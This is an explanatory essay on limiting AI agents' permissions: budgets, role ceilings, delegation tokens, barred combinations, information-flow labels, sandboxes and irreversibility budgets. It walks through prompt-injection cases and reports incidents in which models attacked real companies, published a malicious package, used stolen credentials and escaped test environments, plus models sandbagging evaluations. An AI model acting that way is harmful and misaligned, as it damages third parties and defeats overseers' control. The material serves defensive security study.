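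The result also covers only individual effects, so an agent may read a secret under one permission and reveal it under another without exceeding any ceiling. Similarly, adding a software library and editing a configuration file may each be permitted but together open a route to the network. The paper leaves such sequences as its main open problem and does not measure how often any of these failures happens.

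*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies a similar idea to changes in an agent's surroundings. A trading agent may have permission to trade alone because tests showed it performs well in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer support the permission, so the system might require a person to approve each trade until conditions recover. The system also rejects orders it approved earlier but has not yet carried out. Shajari tested the design only on trading, with a simulated broker.

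### Charging for access

A ceiling limits what an agent may ever do, but it doesn't determine how much of that access the agent should hold at a given moment. One answer is to ration access by risk, which Parkinson and colleagues trace back to 2004. That year JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that the intelligence agencies measure risk in tokens. One token would stand for the risk of giving an average person with a Secret clearance electronic access to one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. Staff would get new tokens each year, and those who ran out would have to ask a manager for more.

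Two later lines of work developed the idea. Conventional multilevel security either allows or refuses access. In 2007 and 2008, researchers proposed a "fuzzy" version with a middle region in which staff could pay for risky access, and then a market where they could see the price before buying. Budget-aware role-based access control followed in 2012 and 2013. Users paid for roles from a budget that expired after each round, which gave them a reason to choose less powerful roles. Extra access cost more, and the price was infinite if it broke separation of duty, the rule that nobody may hold certain pairs of powers, such as requesting a payment and approving it. The system flagged for audit any user who exhausted their budget.

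Under these schemes, users had to think about prices during ordinary work, and administrators had to price every task. The designers also worried that users would spend leftover budget just before it expired. Parkinson and colleagues argue that an agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired. But an agent does not fear an audit, so a system has to enforce the agent's budget.

### Elastic least privilege

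Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege* in October 2026. In their scheme, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions at no cost. It can borrow others from an envelope, a set its owner has approved in advance. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much the agent can pay. In the work on authorization continuity, the ceiling is instead a set of permitted effects.

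In their example, the ceiling forbids a session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something, which is a version of the Rule of Two guideline. A session keeps each of these properties until someone discards the agent's context, even if the agent has given up the permission that introduced it. An agent that has had access to private code therefore cannot write to a public repository later in the session. Per-step filters lack this protection because they do not track what the agent has already read.

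The price of the borrowed permissions, in units per minute, is

price = s × (sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions).

The weight w is again 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the session has a share φ of the combination's properties, then

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The factor s is 1.5 for a request with one of three properties and 3 for a request with two. It would be infinite for a request with all three, but the system refuses such a request before calculating a price. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25 to h, and that addition halves every 30 minutes.

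Because s applies to every permission the agent has borrowed, borrowing one that brings the session closer to the ceiling makes all the others more expensive. An agent therefore gains nothing by building up a dangerous combination a little at a time.

Each permission the agent borrows draws on a budget that refills over time. A loan lasts at most 60/w minutes, which is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can return a permission early so that it stops drawing on the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the component that issues credentials withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. When a request is within the envelope and ceiling but exceeds the remaining budget, the system asks the owner.

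### Fixing the build

Parkinson and colleagues apply the scheme to the GitHub coding assistant. The assistant's baseline permission is to read issues in two public repositories. These issues contain untrusted text, so s starts at 1.5. At minute 40 the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in one of the repositories. It borrows permission to read the code and looks for the fault. At minute 46 it borrows permission to write. Because it can now change a public repository, s rises to 3. At minute 52 it publishes the fix and returns both permissions.

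| Minutes | Borrowed permissions | Price per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

The 1.22 is the value of h for the write request, which came six minutes after the read request. If the assistant had borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have accrued 240 units, at 12 per minute, and held write access for 20 minutes instead of 6.

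These figures come from a short simulation with settings the researchers chose to illustrate the model, not from a test with a real agent. The comparison also combines two kinds of saving. An assistant that borrowed both permissions at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52 would have accumulated 12 × 12 = 144 units. About two thirds of the saving therefore comes from returning permissions promptly, and the rest from reading before asking to write.

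### Whether agents respond to prices

Assigning each tool a privilege cost will reduce the privilege an agent uses only if the costs affect its choices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios, in which an ordinary tool fails once and then works. They added a label to each tool giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10.

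The cost labels made agents less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate fell from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%. But the share of cases in which it tried each ordinary tool once and then used the powerful one rose by 15.1 points, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Labels that gave response times instead of costs did not reduce early use of powerful tools for any model.

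Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege and to retry worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither. Even under the best conditions, five of the eight models did so in fewer than a third of scenarios. The costs were only labels, so the study does not show how the agents would behave if using a tool drew on a limited budget. Newer successors to these models may also respond differently.

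### What the scheme guarantees

Since agents may ignore prices, the scheme's guarantees do not depend on their cooperation. Parkinson and colleagues list these:

- No session ever breaks the ceiling.
- The budget limits how much power the agent can borrow and for how long.
- Borrowed permissions return to the issuer when their time runs out, or sooner if the budget does.
- All this remains true whatever the model does.

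The limit on borrowing can be written as a formula. If e is the total weight w of the borrowed permissions at a given moment, then over any period

∫ e dt ≤ budget at the start + refill during the period + extra credit from the owner.

In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, so over an hour without extra credit the right-hand side is at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. That would let an agent read 15 extra repositories for the whole hour, or write to five, though usually fewer because s and h raise the price. Any enforced budget would give the same guarantee, and the researchers acknowledge that the multipliers and visible prices add nothing to it.

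They also simulate an attack in which the assistant, while summarising issues, reads a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The assistant borrows read access to one private repository each minute. By the eighth, its access uses 49.3 units per minute, and it doesn't have enough units to borrow a ninth. The owner then receives one request for access to 22 private repositories, which looks very strange during an issue summary. The assistant tries twice to open a public pull request, and the ceiling blocks both attempts. It has lost access to the private repositories by the second attempt, but the ceiling still applies because the session counts as having sensitive data.

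The guarantees assume that someone has labelled untrusted text, sensitive data and outside channels correctly, that the baseline respects the ceiling, and that the issuer can withdraw credentials quickly. Parkinson and colleagues think the most demanding assumption is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. This assumption fails if a tool has its own stored password, a server keeps an old token, or a confused deputy acts for the agent with permissions the issuer never granted. The issuer can count only what it has issued, so the agent's effective authority may be much greater than the issuer's records show.

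Parkinson and colleagues also say that the budget limits exposure but not harm. In the example, one minute of write access to a public repository uses about 9 units, and an agent could overwrite a great deal of code in that minute. A leak of private data can take seconds. They recommend that the ceiling forbid irreversible actions, or that a person approve each one. The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. Moving private code into a public repository, for example, requires a special exception or a trusted process that cleans the material first.

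The owner has to choose the baseline and the envelope, and the scheme does not calculate the least set of permissions for any goal. The system suggests adding a permission to the baseline if the agent has borrowed it in enough recent tasks, and removing permissions the agent no longer uses. The owner reviews each suggestion, because frequent use shows that the work needs a permission but does not show that the agent can safely hold it all the time. Parkinson and colleagues warn that many reasonable additions can still add up to far more access than an agent needs.

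## Access by role, as for employees

An owner who keeps adding permissions to an agent's baseline ends up with something like a job role. Some people think organisations should start with a role, because an agent resembles a worker more than a program. An accountant's job is open-ended, like an agent's. Nobody can list in January which files the accountant will open in June, so the employer puts the accountant in the "finance" role instead of working out a new minimum for each request. The role carries standing access, meaning permissions the accountant holds all year, whether or not the day's work uses them.

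### The case for a role

Access granted by role can cover needs that nobody foresaw. An engineer who can reach all of a team's repositories can trace a failing build to a second repository and fix it there. An agent whose permissions were derived from the instruction "fix the build" might have to stop and ask for access.

A role also leaves room for judgement. "Fix the build" has no least set of permissions if the engineer can repair either the faulty library or the code that uses it. This isn't a problem if the role covers both, because a role only has to give enough access for the work. Choosing the better repair is part of the engineer's job.

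Employers also already have identity systems that record who works there, which groups each person belongs to and what each group may open. Microsoft calls agents "digital teammates" and offers to govern them with the same access controls that its customers use for staff. Ibrahim and Li suggest that an assistant could also inherit an employee's rights to documents.

In principle, the least privilege for a role is all the access its tasks require, and no more. But managers rarely list the tasks. They guess, usually granting more access than the role needs, and employers tolerate the excess.

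### What restrains an employee

Employers can tolerate that excess because other things besides permissions restrain their staff. Employers select and train the people they hire, and contracts, the law and possible audits discourage misuse. One person can also do only a limited amount of work in a day. These restraints work less well on agents, though to varying degrees.

A company can select a model much as it selects a job candidate, by testing it and reading what its developer has published. But models may behave differently in tests than in use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to agents, cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed. Job candidates also behave differently when they are being assessed, but misjudging a model affects every copy the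 company runs, not just one hire.

Training teaches staff what their access is for, so most would hesitate over a strange request even if the computer allowed it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the instructions a subordinate carries out without much thought. They say that for current AI systems this zone includes any request that does not trigger a safety filter or conflict with a system instruction. When agents delegate work to other agents, a slightly wrong instruction can pass down the whole chain without any agent questioning it.

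Strangers can also redirect employees, for example with deceptive emails, but agents are more vulnerable because of prompt injection and because copies of the same model tend to fail together. Suppose a deceptive email would fool one employee in a hundred. An attacker who sends it to 100 employees will fool about one. If the company instead runs 100 copies of one model, and the email works on that model, the attacker may fool nearly all of them.

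An employee who abuses their access can lose their job or go to court. An agent has no job or money to lose, so whoever deployed it, or perhaps its developer, bears the consequences. That gives those people a good reason to set its permissions carefully, but it doesn't deter the agent when it chooses an action. Audits don't deter the agent either, though a log of what it did is still useful to investigators.

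Developers train models to avoid misconduct, and a well-trained model may be more scrupulous than some employees, but a company cannot check whether it is. The company can ask an employee's former manager about their conduct, whereas nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights.

The comparison with employees is weakest on speed. Silverlock points out that companies tuned their alarms and rate limits to people, who log in each morning and work at human speed. An agent that can read a database and reach the internet could copy a table to an outside address before such an alarm has finished sampling the traffic. Human supervisors also have trouble keeping up. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively the "span of control", and Tomašev and colleagues say that organisations need to establish how many agents one person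 can oversee without tiring and missing errors.

Agents are easier to manage than employees in some respects. An accountant who lost access every evening and had to justify it again each morning would soon quit. An agent does not resent this, and software can withdraw and restore its access in milliseconds. Avoiding repeated approvals is one of the main reasons for having roles, and it matters less for agents. Agents also weaken the restraints that make roles safe.

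### The agent's own access or its user's

An employee normally has one identity at work, while an agent can either have its own or act in its user's name.

Letting an agent act in the user's name is simple and limits it to what the user can access. Under Microsoft's scheme, an agent with delegated permission to read mail can read only the mail of the user who agreed to it. But it can read all of that user's mail, and unless something marks the agent's requests, other services will treat it as the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can process only text, but the portal treats it as a doctor and shows it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone,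 and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the portal had been able to identify the agent as text-only, it could have asked a person to watch the video.

Giving the agent its own identity fixes this and makes the logs clearer, but it creates a different risk. Suppose a personnel assistant has its own account that can read every employee's file, and any manager may ask it questions. A manager who cannot open a colleague's file can ask the assistant what is in the file, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

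The usual answer is to check both the agent's identity and the authority a user has delegated to it. Ibrahim and Li propose that agents have their own identities, never impersonate users, and act only with delegated authority. Their system checks each action against both and can attach conditions. For example, an employee might let an agent read their mailbox only while it is running inside the company's network.

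South and colleagues worked out how an agent could prove all this to an outside service. They call the result authenticated delegation. It lets the service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth, and uses three tokens:

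- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states the agent's permissions and when they expire.

These tokens establish who is responsible, but the user still has to decide what the delegation token should permit. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a directory or a database. They recommend starting with resources, because someone can list and group resources, but an open-ended task is hard to describe as a set of operations. In their example, the user states that the agent may read and write a project's directories but not the financial folders. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user checks before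 they take effect.

The resulting grant looks more like a role than the minimum access a task needs. With it, an agent asked to correct one spelling mistake could rewrite every file in the project. South and colleagues accept this because the rules protect everything outside the project even if someone tricks the agent.

### Agents as insiders

Companies that compare agents to employees tend to copy the administrative controls of employment but not the broad access employees get. Microsoft's July guidance (2026) recommends giving each agent an identity and a named owner, reviewing its access regularly, and having a quick way to shut it down. It bases the agent's roles on small units of work, such as retrieving knowledge, summarising labelled documents or creating a draft ticket, rather than on teams or the organisation chart.

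If a job involves both gathering evidence and fixing problems, Microsoft suggests separate roles for the two, with extra approval before the agent deletes or exports anything. An agent that needs more access gets it temporarily, then returns to a minimal role when the work is finished. A human employee on the same team would probably hold all of these permissions all the time. Microsoft also recommends checking the combined effect of an agent's roles, since roles that are reasonable individually can together allow a dangerous chain of actions.

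Some access controls designed for employees do not transfer to agents. A common company policy requires every user to confirm a login with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Microsoft's documentation warns that such policies can block agents by accident, and recommends exempting agents and writing separate policies for them. Agents can also share login credentials in a way that employees in a department do not. In Microsoft's identity service, a company creates agents from a "blueprint", which holds the credentials, while each agent has its own permissions. Compass Security (2026) warns that anyone who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect all the agents that depend on it.

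Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, uses the comparison with employees to argue for trusting models less. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, asks companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, a term security teams use for people whose legitimate access could do harm. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems, malicious or not, can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that the company buying a model decides what it can reach, using controls outside the model. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

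In November Nadella told an audience in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, just as an employee does. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, a short comment on that talk, Neely (2026) adds that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account. A company that gives an agent broad access because it is clever has confused what the agent can do with what it should be allowed to do.

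Microsoft sells identity services for agents, so it benefits if customers accept this advice, but the advice is sound. Employers already have procedures for workers they do not fully trust, and an agent that lacks an employee's usual restraints should be treated like those workers. However, Nadella does not specify how much access to grant, so a company could follow his advice and still give an agent a role as broad as the finance department's.

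### Access earned by reputation

New employees often receive more access as they prove themselves, and Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for agents. Agents would hold standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and reversible effects. They would qualify for these permissions through checkable facts, such as belonging to an organisation, holding a safety certificate or having a reputation score above a threshold. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, agents would get access only for the duration of each task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation score suddenly fell, the system would immediately cancel its permissions and any it had passed to other agents.

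Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation score by accepting only easy tasks, and suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills. They also expect reputation to act as an incentive, since a bad record would reduce an agent's future earnings. That probably motivates the company that runs the agent and collects the money, but whether it affects the agent's choices depends on how the company trains and instructs the agent.

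A good record on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks. Suppose an agent completes 999 ordinary tasks and then, on the next one, obeys a planted instruction and leaks a customer list. Its success rate is still 99.9%, but none of the first 999 tasks tested whether it would resist such an instruction. Cancelling its permissions afterwards limits further damage but does not recover the list. Standing access is therefore safest for work whose effects someone can undo, which is where the design already puts it.

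### A role as the ceiling

A role does not have to decide everything an agent holds. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, a paper at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, combines a role with a task-derived grant. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The agent's department may hold it. This role ceiling is a fixed table.
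- A classifier, a small model that sorts requests, predicts from the user's words and the department that the task needs it. The classifier takes no input from the agent, so the agent cannot argue for more.
- It does not complete a barred combination, such as reading the company database and sending data to the internet.

An engineering agent asked to summarise one page of the company's internal wiki would receive permission only to read the wiki, although its role allows twelve other tools. If an attacker manipulates the request so that the classifier grants too much, the agent still can't get more than its role allows or any of the barred combinations.

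To test the design, Noyan invented a software company with six departments and a written policy. A language model wrote 600 requests that the company's employees might make, and in a separate pass a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. In 46 instances, a request needed a permission that its department did not have. Most of these requests were plausible, so the roles were too narrow. For example, staff in Security routinely received outside email, but their role did not let an agent read it. After Noyan widened three sets of roles, clarified the policy in two places and generated the requests again, there were 3 such instances.

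Roles can also lack permissions that agents turn out to need, although much less often than a narrow grant would. The usual fix is to widen the role, which gives the new permission to every agent in the department. The finance role, for example, gained read and write access to the issue tracker because some of the department's requests involved tracking issues.

The follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much access each check removes. It gave the four riskiest permissions a weight of 3, the next eight 2 and the other three 1, so an agent with all 15 permissions scores 12 + 16 + 3 = 31. The study trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

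| What the agent receives | Weighted access removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Everything its role allows | 27.9% | 2% |
| What both the role and the classifier allow | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, minus barred combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The role ceiling removes little access because departments do varied work. The Engineering role alone scores 26 out of 31, and an agent with its full role scores about 22 on average. Adding the classifier reduces this average to just under 5, of which only about half a point is access the task did not need. Roughly 17 of the 22 points granted under the employee model are therefore surplus to the task.

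The 84.4% also includes permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Almost a quarter of tasks lost a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for use in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that at least nine in ten grants are correct. No setting of the classifier met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed but gave 42% at least one they didn't need.

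The barred combinations made no difference to the results because the classifier never granted one, but they matter when the classifier fails. With no classifier, the rules reduced the roles of three departments by between 11.5% and 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% of Engineering's legitimate tasks, 22% of Security's and 31% of Data and Analytics'. A role often contains both halves of a barred pair, so the rule removes one half even from tasks that would never use the two together, as was the case for 56 of the 57 blocked tasks. A better version would refuse one half only after the agent had used the other, but this is untested. The whole design is also untested under attack, since every request in the data was legitimate.

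### What is left of the minimum

In this design, only the classifier is meant to achieve least privilege, and it works within limits that the company set for other reasons. The role ceiling excludes what a department should never touch, and the barred combinations exclude pairs that the company considers too dangerous, whether or not a task needs them.

The classifier can meet or miss that target only if each request has one correct set of permissions. To check the labels, one expert independently labelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model about at least one permission in 20 of them. On review, the expert was wrong in 10 of those cases and the model in 8, and only 2 were ambiguous. The same expert did the review, which may have made the answers look clearer than they were. Even so, there was far more agreement than one would expect if ordinary office requests usually had several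 equally good minimal sets.

Part of the explanation is probably that the company had already chosen between them in its policy. Customer records existed in both the sales system and a copy in the data warehouse, and a request for them could use either. Noyan changed the policy to name the warehouse as the correct source. After that, a request for those records had a least set, because the policy excluded the sales system. A rule that the team announces finished work in the issue tracker would do the same for "let the team know that issue 745 is done". The most useful point in the comparison with employment may be that employees work under hundreds of such conventions, which let the organisation make choices that a user's request leaves open.

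The set is then least-privilege only under the company's rules, which may serve convenience or accuracy more than safety. Permission to read the warehouse is in the riskiest of the three groups, and granting it unnecessarily accounted for about a third of the classifier's remaining excess.

House rules also help less when the agent discovers the work as it goes. In Noyan's example of a production fault, the request seems to need only the issue tracker, but the ticket leads the agent to the source code, and reproducing the bug means running that code. The classifier reads the request only once, at the start, so the system must either stop the work or begin with something close to the full role. Noyan argues that the system can usually remove some access, such as permission to post in the team's chat while debugging. But many teams expect regular updates there during a fault, and an engineer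 with an ordinary role could post them.

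## Limiting consequences instead of privileges

A company that will not accept a leak of customer records can close one route to it by barring an agent from having access to both the customer database and the internet. It can do this without knowing what any task requires. Several designs for securing agents extend this idea by limiting the harm an agent could do and letting it hold any permissions that fit within the limit, whether or not the task needs them.

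Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper gives this approach some support, because their main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Limiting consequences serves the same purpose without having to find the smallest set of permissions. An agent with 20 unneeded permissions violates least privilege, but if none of them lets it do more harm than its owner can accept, the owner still has most of the protection. The approach serves their other aims less well, since surplus permissions still create more unintended interactions and leave more programs to audit after a misuse.

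### Barred combinations

The best-known limit of this kind comes from Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and a way to communicate externally. If any of these is missing, a stranger cannot use the agent to steal the data, because there is nothing to steal, the stranger cannot reach the agent, or the agent cannot send the data out. The attack on the GitHub assistant worked because one server supplied all three.

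Willison prefers this rule to products that try to detect planted instructions, whose makers often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison describes stronger evidence from a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, repeatedly adjusting their attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of those defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

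Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here lasts as long as the model's context, the text it is working from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

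Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could tell it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real mail, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. All three options satisfy the rule, so it does not determine which is best. That depends on what the user wants the assistant for.

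The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly in its third property. The trifecta covers only data theft, but an attacker may instead want an agent to delete files or approve a payment, so the Rule of Two also covers changes of state. Willison welcomed this, but later objected that Meta's diagram labels untrustworthy input combined with state change as "safe". An agent that fixes a public project's code has no private data to leak, but a stranger's instruction could still make it damage the code. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict that pair of properties as well as all three together, and Willison regrets that this makes the rule less simple.

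Designers also disagree about whether an agent may swap one property for another within a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose would prevent this, because a session keeps every property it has ever had. Their stricter rule is clearly right for data, since the agent cannot unread a private file. It is less obviously right for communication, which software can switch off. The remaining danger is that the agent has already set something up outside, such as a scheduled job that will later collect the data.

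Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it. The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes production systems and reads only material from trusted authors. It satisfies the rule but could still delete a production database by mistake.

### Limits on where data may go

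A rule that bars a combination of privileges treats a session as either having private data or not, while information-flow control tracks individual pieces of data. Software labels each piece, works out labels for anything derived from it, and checks the labels when the agent tries to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built on this principle.

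One label records who may read the data. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read issue 745, and Ana and Dev may read a private budget. Text that an agent writes after seeing both gets the readers common to both:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Dev} = {Ana}.

The agent may send data only to places where every reader is allowed to see that data. Ben and Carla can read comments on the issue but not the budget, so the system blocks the comment. It would do so even if a planted instruction had taken full control of the agent, and nobody had to decide whether the task required the budget.

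A second label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. This rule is more restrictive in practice, because once the model has read one stranger's email, all its later decisions count as untrusted and it can do very little.

FIDES and a similar system, CaMeL, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The software stores the emails in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to write the summary into another variable, and then sends that variable to the colleague. An instruction planted in the emails could spoil the summary but not change the recipient.

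Some plans depend on what the emails contain. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. In FIDES, the second model can tell the planner whether anyone has with a single yes or no, which gives a stranger very little influence over the planner. The planner can also read the whole text, but it then loses permission to take consequential actions. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plans cannot depend on what its tools return.

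Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent obeyed 152 planted instructions. With the label checks switched on, none of the attacks that broke the policy succeeded, but the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
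| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed half the tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of the gap came from using an older model, since FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1. Much of the rest comes from the limit itself. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

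No attacks succeeded, partly because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing which attacks it would face.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to these systems. Unprotected agents in real products usually ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break the policy. On AgentDojo, simple label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans around them, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

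Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine questions, but the user has to read the list carefully, because an eleventh job planted by an attacker would also become trusted.

FIDES controls data that the agent copies from one place to another, but even when every label is correct, an observer can infer private information from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a confidential plan and then visits one of two public websites, depending on whether a merger will go ahead. Anyone who sees which site it visited learns whether the merger will go ahead. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because stopping it would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

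### Isolation in a disposable environment

An owner can also give the agent full permissions in an environment where it can do little harm. The coding assistant could have every permission on a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. The machine would hold a copy of the repository but have no passwords or network connection. If the assistant destroys the files, the user can start a new machine with a fresh copy. Meta suggests something similar for a research assistant, which would use a browser that is not logged in to any of the user's accounts.

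The user still has to check any code taken out of the machine before running it elsewhere. The protection also depends on the machine actually being isolated, and in 2026 several machines were not.

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. In July the company searched 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, and it reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, although their instructions said they did not.

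In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

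Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also corrects Anthropic's July account, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Even so, Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

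The limit in these incidents, "no internet access", was clear, and nobody had to work it out from the details of an exercise, but it was not in place. The incidents are therefore not evidence that anyone chose the wrong limit. A least-privilege grant would have failed in the same way if someone had misconfigured it. One advantage of a limit this simple is that people can test it before the work starts by trying to connect to the internet from inside the machine. Anthropic lists that kind of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

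The mistake was also serious because other precautions depended on the limit. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds to released versions, because it wanted to measure their full ability and believed the environment was sealed. The instructions described everything as a simulation, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fair targets.

A correctly configured boundary can fail too. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People also sometimes open the boundary on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a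 series of unauthorised actions.

### Charging for what cannot be undone

Agents often have to act on real systems, where no one can throw the results away, so an owner may want to limit actions with permanent effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into four classes based on whether they change nothing, can be exactly reversed, can only be compensated for, or can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Reading a file changes nothing, and renaming it can be exactly reversed. Cancelling a hotel booking for a fee only compensates for the booking, since the fee is lost. Once an agent has taken an action, better models or better planning cannot reduce what it takes to undo it.

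Sorting real actions by reversibility is harder than this suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of an edit to a private file, which seems reversible if someone saved a copy, but restoring the copy could erase a colleague's later work. The paper proposes five classes and by default calls for asking a person before any action in the three least reversible ones. An action's class depends on the recovery methods the owner says are available, so it is wrong if a claimed backup does not exist. Even an action that someone can compensate for may do serious harm first.

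Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, puts a price on each action instead. The price is an estimate of the loss that would remain after every refund, repair and cancellation. It is deliberately high, set so that the true loss should exceed it only 5% of the time. Software outside the agents keeps a running total and allows an action with price *c* only if

reserved losses + losses already incurred + *c* ≤ budget.

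The software refuses an action if the budget for the agent, its project or the whole company is too small. Unlike elastic least privilege, which charges an agent for holding permissions, this scheme charges for what the agent does with them.

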